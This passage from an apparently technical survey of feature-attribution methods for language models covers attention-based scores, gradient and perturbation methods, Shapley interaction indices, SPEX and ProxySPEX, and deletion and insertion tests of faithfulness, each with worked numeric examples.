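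Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. No trained model had produced those weights, so the experiment did not show that a model could make the same predictions while attending to other words. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

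Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. On some of the datasets this hardly reduced accuracy, so the models did not need attention there, and those datasets could not show whether attention explains a model's predictions. They then trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention, and partly succeeded. But when they gave the attention weights to a simpler classifier that looked at each word separately, the original weights were more useful than the new ones. They concluded that the original attention had captured something about the task.

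The reply shows that attention weights can carry information about which words matter, but it does not show that a large weight on a word means the word changed the output, which readers of a heat map usually assume.

Transformers make the problem harder because they have many heads and layers. Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer, adds an equal share for the vector that each position carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the resulting tables together across layers. In the apple example, rollout gave 0.17 to the start-of-text marker and 0.06 to each of the other tokens.

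### Adding the rest of the layer

An attention weight doesn't reflect the size of the vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, less than the 0.4 from a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of including vector size and other parts of the layer in an attribution method. Each version was applied to BERT and compared by rank correlation with gradient times input, using the L2 norm. The residual connection in the table is the path by which a position keeps its old vector.

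| What the scores include | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights and vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| The same, plus the residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus both normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Raw attention was almost unrelated to the gradient scores, and most of the improvement came from the vector lengths and the residual connection. The fourth row shows that a more complete account of the layer can make agreement much worse, in this case until the second normalisation was included with the first. Agreement with gradient times input does not prove faithfulness, since that method has its own faults. The scores in *GlobEnc* leave out the direct effect of the feed-forward network, and they have no sign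 because they are lengths.

Another approach multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the target with respect to that weight. A large weight then counts only if changing it would affect the output. Eggen and colleagues set negative gradients to zero, average the products over all heads and layers, and use the results to define a value function for Shapley values. This avoids running the model for every coalition.

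In the simplest of Eggen and colleagues' three versions, a coalition's value is the sum of its tokens' products. This sum includes no interactions between tokens, so each token's Shapley value is its own product and the Shapley calculation changes nothing. They point out that such scores describe the model only as well as the simplified value function does.

### HETA: attention, curvature and masking together

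Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three measurements for models that predict the next token. The score of token i is

Mᵢ × (0.5 Sᵢ + 0.5 Iᵢ)

In HETA, Mᵢ is a version of attention rollout that includes vector lengths, scaled so that the values for all tokens add up to 1. Sᵢ measures curvature using second derivatives, which show how fast the gradient changes and can also serve as interaction scores. Iᵢ is the change in the probabilities of all possible next tokens when token i is masked. All three are zero or positive, so HETA does not show whether a token raises or lowers the output's score.

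Second derivatives are added because a gradient can vanish where a word still matters. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate this with max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), where the output is flat. They note that Integrated Gradients also gives zero from a baseline of (−1, −1). But Integrated Gradients divides the difference in output between the baseline and the input among the features, and here the output is 0 at both points, so zero is the correct result for that method.

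Second derivatives do not solve the problem either, because they are zero wherever the function is flat. For min(1, a + b) with both words present, the first and second derivatives are zero, and masking one word does not change the output. HETA would give both words a score of 0, as leave-one-out does.

Pramanik and colleagues also define the curvature term inconsistently. The estimator in the main text uses only second derivatives within one token's own vector, while a definition in the appendix also includes pairs of tokens. For the "not good" formula, the first gives 0 for both words and the second gives 3 for both.

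The HETA paper compares the method with nine others on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Its main measure is how far the output shifts when tokens are perturbed according to their scores. With GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, HETA scored 10.3 on a task about related words separated by distracting sentences. The best of the other methods scored 2.05, and Integrated Gradients scored 1.87.

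HETA's lead almost disappears on a more familiar test, which deletes the highest-scoring tokens first. For the same model and task, HETA scored 0.60, a method called GiLOT 0.59 and Integrated Gradients 0.52.

A third test joined a passage from a story to a passage containing the answer to a science question. It measured the share of the score on the relevant words minus the share on the story. Since all shares add up to 1, no method should exceed 1, yet the reported results for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10. These results do not fit the definition, so the deletion test is the safer guide to the size of HETA's advantage.

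HETA is also slow for a method that uses derivatives, because it masks every token in turn. Explaining 1,000 texts of 512 tokens with GPT-J took 455 seconds on one large graphics processor. For texts of 2,048 tokens it took 1,230 seconds. Approximations reduced this to 580 seconds and lowered the deletion score from 0.58 to 0.55.

### Jacobian Scopes: one backward pass

The three Scopes of Liu and colleagues, which explain one token's logit, the probabilities of all tokens or the model's certainty, share one formula. Let y be the model's final vector and Jₜ the table of derivatives of y with respect to the vector of input token t. The influence of that token is

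‖vᵀJₜ‖₂

where v is the direction in y that represents the chosen target. This is the largest change in that direction that a tiny shift of fixed length in the token's vector could cause. Calculating the whole table would take one backward pass for every number in y, often thousands. The formula needs only one pass, because software can differentiate the single number vᵀy directly. In one example the backward pass took 0.027 seconds, less than the 0.069 seconds of the forward pass.

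For a single logit, the formula is the L2 norm of the plain gradient. Liu and colleagues compared this Scope and the other two with gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, they replaced the vectors of each passage's highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. One dataset tests whether a model can use distant context to predict the last word of a passage, and the other consists of translations from German.

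The best Scope did significantly better than the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients did better on translation with Gemma 3 4B. The gains were mostly small. With Llama 3.2 1B on the last-word task, the score was −1.32 for the best Scope, −1.28 for gradient times input and −0.26 for random tokens. The largest gain was with Qwen2.5 3B on the same task, where the best Scope scored −1.55 and the best older method scored −1.39.

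The comparison slightly favours the Scopes, because it is always between the best of three Scopes and the best of two older methods, chosen on the same passages. When the researchers inserted padding tokens instead of zeros, a Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations. But with Gemma 3 1B, the gradient methods then performed nearly equally well, and not much better than random choice.

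The Scopes that consider all tokens or the model's certainty usually did better than the one that explains the correct token, although the test measures only the correct token's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the likely predictions depend on the same input tokens that shift the whole set of predictions. Integrated Gradients did no better than gradient times input in most combinations and sometimes did far worse, despite needing 20 times as many gradient calculations. With Gemma 3 1B on the last-word task, it scored −0.69 and gradient times input scored −1.56.

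### Gradients or perturbation

For someone choosing between the two families, the main practical differences are these:

| | Gradient methods | Perturbation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The weights, and software that can differentiate the model | Inputs and outputs |
| Work for n tokens | One forward and one backward pass, or about 20 of each for Integrated Gradients | n + 1 forward passes for leave-one-out, often many more for Shapley values |
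| Sign | Kept by the sum, lost in the L2 norm | Kept for a logit or log-odds, lost when the target is the similarity between answers |
| Size of the change | Very small, or a path of small steps | A whole word, phrase or sentence |

At the speeds that Liu and colleagues measured, a gradient score would take about a tenth of a second, while leave-one-out for 100 tokens would take about 7 seconds if the model processed the altered texts one after another. The difference is smaller on hardware that can process many texts at once, and a backward pass needs extra memory for intermediate results. Gradients still save substantial time when the prompt is long and the model is large.

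Editing a text cannot shift the vector for "good" by just a thousandth, so a gradient score is always a prediction about the effect of real edits, and it can be wrong if the model responds differently to large changes. A perturbation score comes from an actual edit, although the edited text may be unlike anything in the training data.

When the weights are available and the text is long, a sensible procedure is to rank the tokens by gradient and then remove the top-ranked ones, one at a time and in pairs. Removing them shows whether each token raises or lowers the model's output, and checks the effect predicted from the gradient. Redundant evidence can have gradients near zero and rank too low to be tested, so it is worth removing whole sentences, alone and in combination, before relying on the ranking.

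## Measuring words that act together

A single-word score cannot show whether the word acted alone. To find out, a method has to remove two words separately and together and compare the results. For "not good", the comparison gives −1.5 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −3, the weight of the two-word feature. Shapley values divide the −3 equally between the two words, giving final scores of +0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not". But a model with a weight of +0.5 for "good", −2 for "not" and no two-word feature would get the same scores for this text. A reader who sees only the scores therefore cannot tell whether "not" lowers the output by a fixed amount or, as in the original model, turns praise into criticism.

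### Different rules, identical scores

Suppose two words, a and b, together raise the log-odds by 4. At least three rules with the same Shapley values could produce this increase.

| Rule | Neither word | a alone | b alone | Both | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word adds 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| AND: both words needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 and 2 | +4 |
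| OR: either word is enough | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 and 2 | −4 |

Leave-one-out does separate these rules, because it gives each word a score of 2 under the first, 4 under the second and 0 under the third. With two words, the leave-one-out score minus the Shapley value is always half the interaction. In a longer text, a difference between the two scores shows that a word interacts with other words, but not which ones.

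An interaction is positive when two words' joint effect on the target is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when it is less. The sign does not indicate the words' sentiment. If "dull" and "boring" each lower the log-odds by 2 but together lower them by only 3, their interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1.

Idioms resemble the AND rule, since no word in "break a leg" suggests good luck without the others. Words also act together when a model matches a claim with its evidence. In a fact-checking example from Sun's thesis, the highest-scoring tokens could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but those scores would not show that the model had matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence. If it had, changing the name in only one place should affect the verdict, but changing it in both should not.

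### The Shapley interaction index

In a longer text, the interaction between two words can depend on which other words are present. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all coalitions S of the other words:

φᵢⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)]

"Not good" has no other words, so the only coalition is the empty one and the index is −3. Context matters when, for example, any one of three words is enough to raise the log-odds by 4. Without the third word, the interaction of the first two is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4. With it, the interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 0. The index is the average of these two values, −2.

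Pair scores from this index do not add up to the model's output. If three words lower the log-odds by 3 only when all are present, each of the three pairs gets −1.5, for a total of −4.5. The Shapley–Taylor index corrects this by dividing the effect of a larger group equally among its pairs, so each pair gets −1 and the total is −3. Because the two indices can give the same pair different scores for the same model, a pair score is hard to interpret unless the explanation names the index.

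### Recovering planted rules

Delaunay's experiment with code words also tested how well pair scores identify a rule. The analysis covered only cases where the model had followed the rule in its prompt. Delaunay took the highest-ranked words from each explanation, few enough to need at most 64 coalitions, and calculated the index for every pair of them. Delaunay counted a rule as recovered if the code words formed the top pairs and their interactions had the right sign, negative for OR and positive for AND.

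| Planted rule | Evaluations | Recovered with probabilities | Recovered with log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words is enough | 28 | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any of three words is enough | 28 | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Two words needed together | 26 | 100% | 92.0% |

For the two-word OR rule, the probability version gave the correct sign in 27 of 28 evaluations, so most of its five failures must have come from ranking another pair above the code words.

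Delaunay also tried a measure that takes less compute, which removes the two words only from the full text. With three interchangeable code words, it recovered the rule in 1 of 28 evaluations on either scale. As the arithmetic above shows, the interaction is zero when the third code word is still present, and changing the target does not fix this.

KernelSHAP's single-word scores found all the code words under both OR rules. With two code words, leave-one-out found 71% of them and LIME found 89%. With three, leave-one-out found 64% and LIME found 57%. The pair scores were needed only to establish how the words combined. Real texts are harder because their words rarely follow such clear-cut rules and an important word may be left off the shortlist.

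### Integrated Hessians

For models with accessible weights, second derivatives offer another way to measure interactions. An Integrated Gradients score for word i is itself a function of all the words in the text. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply Integrated Gradients a second time, to that function, to measure how much word j contributed to the score of word i. For two different words, the result is

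Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

The method is called Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. In the formula 2g − 0.5n − 3gn for "not good", the second derivative with respect to g and n is −3 everywhere. The average of αβ is ¼, so Γ is −3 × ¼ = −0.75.

| | "good" | "not" | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
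| "not" | −0.75 | −1.25 | −2 |

The row totals are the Integrated Gradients scores, and the whole table adds up to −1.5. Half of the −3 is in the two pair cells, −0.75 in each, and the other half is in the words' own cells. A reader who compared −0.75 with the −3 from the Shapley interaction index would wrongly conclude that the methods disagree about the model.

Many networks use ReLU, the function max(0, x), whose graph consists of two straight lines. Its second derivative is zero except at the bend, so the method would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU, without retraining, with the smooth curve (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)), which approaches ReLU as β grows. This lets the method detect interactions, but their measured size depends on how the network represents them. For example, the small ReLU network from the previous section gives the same output as the formula for all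 four texts, but with a very close approximation to ReLU, its pair score is −0.52 instead of −0.75.

Janizek and colleagues used the method to compare two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". This difference suggests why the transformer was more accurate overall (91% against 82%), though a single example can't prove it.

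### Scoring a phrase as a whole

Pairs are awkward for idioms and clauses, so some methods score phrases directly. Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced contextual decomposition in 2018 for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The method splits every internal vector h into two parts:

h = β + γ

where β comes from the chosen phrase and γ contains everything else. A linear layer keeps the parts separate, because W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ. When the network multiplies two vectors, any product of a β part with a γ part goes to γ. For a curved function such as tanh, the method averages the effect of adding β first and adding it last:

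½ [tanh(β) + tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)]

The phrase's score is its part of the final output. In the "not good" formula, these rules give 2 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −1.5 for the phrase. Subtracting both word scores from the phrase score gives −3 again.

Janizek and colleagues saw no straightforward way to extend contextual decomposition to the attention layers of transformers. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, add that its interaction-measuring versions can handle only neighbouring words, so they cannot match a claim with distant evidence.

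Jin and colleagues argued in 2019 that a phrase's score should not depend on the particular words around it. Their method, sampling and occlusion, replaces the neighbouring words with samples from a language model and measures the effect of removing the phrase in each sampled context:

φ(p) = average over contexts c of [f(p, c) − f(blank, c)]

Suppose again that the word before "good" is "very" or "really" 70% of the time and "not" 30% of the time. Removing "good" lowers the log-odds by 2 in the first case and raises them by 1 in the second. Its average score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1, although its leave-one-out score in "not good" is −1. Because the average reflects what "good" usually contributes, comparing it with the phrase's score of −1.5 shows that "not" has reversed the effect of "good".

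### Splitting a sentence at its weakest interaction

A reader still has to choose the phrases. HEDGE, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed, finds them by cutting up the text:

1. Start with the whole text as one span.
2. For every possible cut, calculate the interaction between the two parts it would create.
3. Cut where this interaction is lowest, and score the two new spans.
4. Repeat until every span is one word, which takes n − 1 cuts for n words.

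The target is the probability of the predicted class. For "film not good", the small sentiment model predicts "negative" and gives "film" no weight. The interaction between the parts separated by a cut is 0 after "film" and 0.82 − 0.62 − 0.12 + 0.50 = 0.58 after "not". HEDGE therefore cuts after "film" and keeps "not good" together until the second step.

HEDGE scores a span by replacing the rest of the text with padding and subtracting the probability of the most likely other class from that of the predicted class. "Not good" gets 0.64, "good" gets −0.76 and "not" gets 0.24. The word scores do not sum to the phrase's score, but they show a positive word inside a negative phrase. In longer texts, calculating a span's interaction with all the others would take too many model runs, so HEDGE considers only two neighbouring spans.

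HEDGE's published formula picks the lowest interaction, even when another is closer to zero. Two redundant words have a negative interaction, so HEDGE may separate them before words that do not interact at all. Its hierarchy therefore suits negation better than repeated evidence.

In one positive film review, HEDGE identified "not a bad" as a phrase important to BERT's prediction, which was correct. An LSTM did not capture the interaction between these words, and "bad" pushed it towards the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues also took the top phrase from each text and scattered its words at random through the rest. This lowered BERT's probability for its original prediction by 0.124 on short reviews and 0.103 on long ones, compared with 0.020 and 0.050 for the LSTM. BERT seems to depend more on these phrases staying intact, although scattering the words also damages the grammar.

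Nine people then guessed the LSTM's predictions from the top word or phrase, which was at most five words long. They were right 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 82% with leave-one-out. HEDGE's advantage over LIME is small, and its phrases give people more text to read.

### The number of possible groups

Most methods that score interactions have to list every group up to a chosen size. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) put the practical limit of earlier methods at about 20 units. Their method, SPEX, can handle about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups matter.

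It starts by rewriting the value function with one coefficient F for every group of words T:

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. Each term's sign depends on whether S contains an even or odd number of the words in T. For "not good", the coefficients are 0 for the empty group, −0.25 for "good", 1 for "not" and −0.75 for the pair. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 recovers the interaction of −3.

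If most coefficients are close to zero, a method does not have to examine them one by one. SPEX chooses its altered texts so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins, many of which contain only one large coefficient. To identify the group of words each large coefficient belongs to, it switches selected words from present to absent, or back, in all the texts. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched words. For the group of "not" and "good", switching "not" alone reverses the sign, while switching both words leaves it unchanged.

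SPEX takes these sets of switches from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over a noisy line. The pattern of signs identifies the group much as a received signal identifies a message. With Kang and colleagues' settings, the number of runs is about

3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n

which is roughly 25,500 for 100 units and 38,300 for 1,000. Ten times as many units need only one and a half times as many runs.

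R² measures an explanation's accuracy as the share of the variation in the model's output across randomly masked texts that the explanation predicts. For the four versions of "not good", Shapley values have an R² of 0.31, and the best possible single-word scores have an R² of 0.65. Adding one term for the word pair raises R² to 1. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX improved on single-unit methods by up to about 20%.

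In one example, an ordinary attribution method gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress", while SPEX attributed the praise to the two words together. In another, the answer to a question depended on three of 128 sentences, and SPEX ranked those three as the strongest group of three.

In a third example, a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle, and this explanation fits the interaction better than it fits the scores for "trolley" alone.

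### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold at equal accuracy by using a second regularity, which is that important large groups usually contain important smaller ones. In 20 examples from sentiment analysis and image captioning, when they dropped one unit from an important group, the remaining group was also important more than 80% of the time.

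ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked texts and trains gradient-boosted trees, many small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones, to predict the outputs. Trees suit this kind of structure because they tend to split on a single useful word first and then on the words that modify its effect. An algorithm then reads the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees, without running the model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy.

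ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than the lasso, the regression that ContextCite also uses. The lasso, which had no terms for interactions, stopped improving as the number of runs grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving.

The method still takes a lot of computation. Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masked texts for an input of n words, so a 512-word review would need 9,216 to 36,864 runs of the model. Fitting the trees also takes time, so the tenfold reduction in runs made the method only about three times faster than SPEX for DistilBERT and five times faster for a larger image-and-text model.

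ProxySPEX works less well if a large group matters but its parts do not. For example, a model may respond to either of two words but not to both. Averaged over all texts, neither word changes the output, so a tree that adds one word at a time does not improve its predictions by adding either. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees perform poorly on functions without the nested structure.

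### Whether interactions follow grammar

Accurate predictions for masked texts do not prove that a method has found the rule a model uses. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore trained small networks on two artificial languages until the networks made no errors, which meant they must have learned the grammar. In one language, the first two symbols had to match, and in the other, two types of brackets had to open and close in the right order.

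They then checked whether the symbols that depend on each other had the strongest interactions. A score of 1 means they always did, and random interactions score about 0.5. The table includes results for RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT that they had trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. For RoBERTa, they checked each word's interaction with its grammatical parent, such as a subject's verb. "Group removal" is the effect of removing both words together, without subtracting their separate effects.

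| Task, and what replaced absent symbols | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor index | Group removal | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching symbols, zeros | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Matching symbols, samples from correct strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets, zeros | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Brackets, the other bracket type | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
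| English, zeros | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| English, padding | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

The choice of replacement for absent symbols mattered at least as much as the method. On the bracket language, both Shapley indices were close to random when zeros replaced absent brackets, but perfect when brackets of the other type did. Zeros worked fairly well in English, so results on the artificial language did not predict which replacement would work in a real one. When a method finds no interaction between two words, the reason may be a poor choice of replacement.

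*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured interactions between pairs of tokens in BERT and GPT-2, using English Wikipedia text, which has no known rule. It used a simplified Shapley–Taylor index that removes tokens only from the full text and reports only the size of the interaction. Interactions were weaker when the two tokens were further apart and when they were further from the word the model was predicting.

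Among tokens the same distance apart, those with a closer grammatical connection tended to interact more strongly. This pattern was clearer in BERT than in GPT-2. Tokens inside fixed expressions also interacted more than average, consistently in BERT but mainly at longer distances in GPT-2. However, BERT showed weaker interactions between pieces of the same word. Singhvi and colleagues think this is because each piece is easy to predict from the others.

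Jumelet and Zuidema's English results may partly reflect the distance between words. A word's grammatical parent is often close by, so a method could score well above 0.5 merely by giving neighbouring words strong interactions. Singhvi and colleagues controlled for distance and still found a link with grammar, which is better evidence that the models use grammar. However, their measure can miss words that are redundant with several others, as can Delaunay's, which takes less compute.

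### Tokens, token pairs and span pairs compared

In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) tested whether explanations built from pairs are better overall. They used two tasks that require comparing two texts: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and checking a claim against evidence. For each task, they sampled 4,000 examples from each of the training, development and test sets, and explained the outputs of BERT and of BART, an older encoder-decoder model.

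The researchers compared explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. Each pair had one token or span from each text. Each type of explanation came in three versions, based on Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients. To form spans, an algorithm grouped tokens with strong connections and averaged their pair scores. Two spans contain more words than two tokens, so the researchers adjusted the number of highlighted items until every explanation covered the same number of distinct tokens.

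| Property | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Does removing the highlighted tokens change the label? | Single tokens |
| Sufficiency | Do the highlighted tokens alone preserve the label? | Span pairs |
| Agreement with people on tokens | Do the tokens match human annotations? | Both kinds of pairs |
| Agreement with people on connections | Do the pairs match human annotations? | Span pairs |
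| Simulatability | Do explanations help a second model predict the first one's labels? | Span pairs |
| Complexity | Do a few items hold most of the total score? | Span pairs and single tokens |

Span pairs did best on most properties but not on comprehensiveness, plausibly because a span includes unimportant words between important ones, and under a fixed limit these take the place of other words the model needs. The same unimportant words could help with sufficiency by preserving readable fragments.

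Sun and colleagues measure complexity as entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is an item's share of the total score. Ten equal scores have an entropy of 2.30, and if one item has the whole total, the entropy is 0. Entropy measures how concentrated the scores are, not how long a person needs to understand a connection between two passages. The simulatability test also used a trained model in place of people. The results support using span pairs to compare texts, but do not show that readers find them easier to understand.

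### When the extra detail is worth reading

Both SPEX papers list as a limitation that interactions are hard to read. A faithful reconstruction with 200 coefficients is no use as a heat map, and colours on single words cannot show that "not" affects "good" but not "film". The gains of 15% to 25% also come from texts with about half of their units masked, so they matter less to someone who only wants to know the effect of deleting one word.

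Pair scores are worth computing when a text contains negation or repeated evidence, or when the model has to match one passage with another. Even then, a reader needs only a few of them. Six words form 15 pairs, and scoring them takes 64 model runs. For the pair that matters most, a list of the four outputs is clearer than an interaction index.

Choosing the six words by their Shapley values can leave out a word whose effects cancel. If the pair's weight were −4, for example, "good" would have a Shapley value of 0 but a leave-one-out score of −2, and the gap between the two scores would reveal the interaction. Adding the words with the largest gaps to the shortlist takes only n + 1 more runs, though it can still miss a word whose interactions with several others cancel out.

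## Testing whether the scores describe the model

Some studies judge attribution scores only by whether they look right, as a heat map does when it highlights "wonderful" in a positive review. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* credits Integrated Gradients with high faithfulness, but it judged this by inspecting the highlighted tokens and asking whether they could plausibly have influenced the prediction, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Nobody has an independent record of a large network's reasoning to compare the scores with, so researchers instead change the text and check whether the model's output responds as it should if the scores are accurate.

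### Removing the highest-scoring words

The most common tests start from the ranking. Researchers sort the words from the highest score to the lowest, remove some of them, and record p, the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Delaunay uses the two standard measures:

Comprehensiveness(k) = p(full text) − p(text without the top k words)

Sufficiency(k) = p(full text) − p(top k words alone)

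If the top words matter, removing them should lower p a lot, and keeping them and removing the rest should lower it only a little. A good ranking therefore has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. The results depend on k, so Delaunay averages them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

A deletion curve shows p as the words disappear one at a time, highest score first, until the text is empty. An insertion curve shows p as they return to an empty text in the same order. If p₀ to pₙ are the probabilities along the curve, the area under it is

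(1/n) × Σⱼ (pⱼ₋₁ + pⱼ)/2, for j from 1 to n

A small area is good for deletion and a large one is good for insertion.

For example, the small sentiment model predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.82 for the text "film not good", in which "film" has no weight. Leave-one-out scores for the log-odds of "negative" are 3.5 for "not", 1 for "good" and 0 for "film". The Shapley values are 2 for "not", −0.5 for "good" and 0 for "film", so "film" moves up to second place. The table compares these two rankings with a poor one that puts "good" first.

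| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | Sufficiency, k = 1 | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: not, good, film | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Shapley values: not, film, good | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Poor ranking: good, not, film | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The poor ranking comes last on every measure. But the Shapley ranking does best on deletion and the leave-one-out ranking does best on insertion, although both come from exact calculations on the same model. After "not" is deleted, "good" pushes the model's prediction toward "positive", so p stays low for longer if "good" remains in the text. In the insertion test, adding "good" right after "not" completes the phrase "not good", so p rises sooner. If a paper reports only one of the two curves, its choice of curve can determine which ranking comes out best.

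### Why these tests are partly circular

If a test removes one word in the same way as leave-one-out did, a gradient method can at best tie with leave-one-out, which has already tried every possible removal and put the word with the largest effect first. The same problem arises with more words. A program that tried every set of k words would reach the highest possible comprehensiveness by definition, but it would show only which deletions lower the model's output the most.

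The circularity is harmless for a user who wants to know what deletions do, because the test measures exactly that. It becomes a problem when researchers use the result to decide whether gradient or perturbation methods describe models better, since perturbation methods, unlike gradient methods, score words by deleting them, as the test does.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, also object that there is no true explanation to check the result against and that the altered texts are unlike the model's training data. A placeholder token that is disruptive in itself will lower p whichever word it replaces, making every ranking look better than it is. A table of comprehensiveness scores therefore needs a row for a random ranking, to show how much p drops when words are removed at random.

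### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test for image models that avoids the unfamiliar inputs. For text it would work as follows:

1. Train a classifier and score the words of every training and test text.
2. Remove the same share of top-scoring words, such as 10%, from every text.
3. Train a new classifier on the shortened training texts and measure its accuracy on the shortened test texts.
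4. Do the same with words chosen at random.

If the scores picked out informative words, removing those words should reduce accuracy more than removing random words does. The new classifier was trained on text with gaps, so the drop can no longer be explained by the gaps being unfamiliar.

However, the test now examines a different classifier. Suppose that the original one relies entirely on "customer", and that "service" always occurs alongside it. If the scores are accurate, "customer" will be removed everywhere, but the new classifier will learn to use "service" and be just as accurate, so the scores will fail the test. The new classifier may also be able to guess the label from where the gaps are, for example if a method mostly marks adjectives in negative reviews and nouns in positive ones. The test also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separate training run for each method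 at each share of removed words.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also create texts for which they know the right answer in advance. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) uses partly artificial data in which certain words give away the label. If a trained classifier relies on such a shortcut, an attribution method meant to find the most relevant words should rank the shortcut at the top.

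They tested four classes of attribution method on BERT and LSTMs, using several datasets and kinds of shortcut. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. The configuration matters as much as the method. Ye and colleagues report that the study found Integrated Gradients worked better for BERT when the baseline was a mask token rather than padding or zeros.

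Before concluding that an attribution method has failed, researchers have to check that the model uses the shortcut. Delaunay planted rules in prompts instead of training data, and the smallest model followed only 33.7% of them, so most of its answers could not be used to test attribution methods. A method that misses an obvious planted word is unlikely to do well on real text, but a method that finds one may still miss weak evidence scattered across a paragraph.

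### Gradient against perturbation methods in 2020

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues carried out an early large comparison, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020). The gradient methods they tested included plain gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation, each with both the mean and the L2 norm used to get one score per token. Atanasova's thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), reports the main finding that gradient methods performed best across three tasks and three types of model.

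This result is now mainly of historical interest. The models came before today's large language models, and one of the properties compared, agreement with the words that people had marked as important, does not concern faithfulness. Sun and colleagues also cite ERASER, a benchmark from the same year, as evidence that methods that remove words are often the most faithful. ERASER introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so its tests also remove words.

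### Removal tests on a current model

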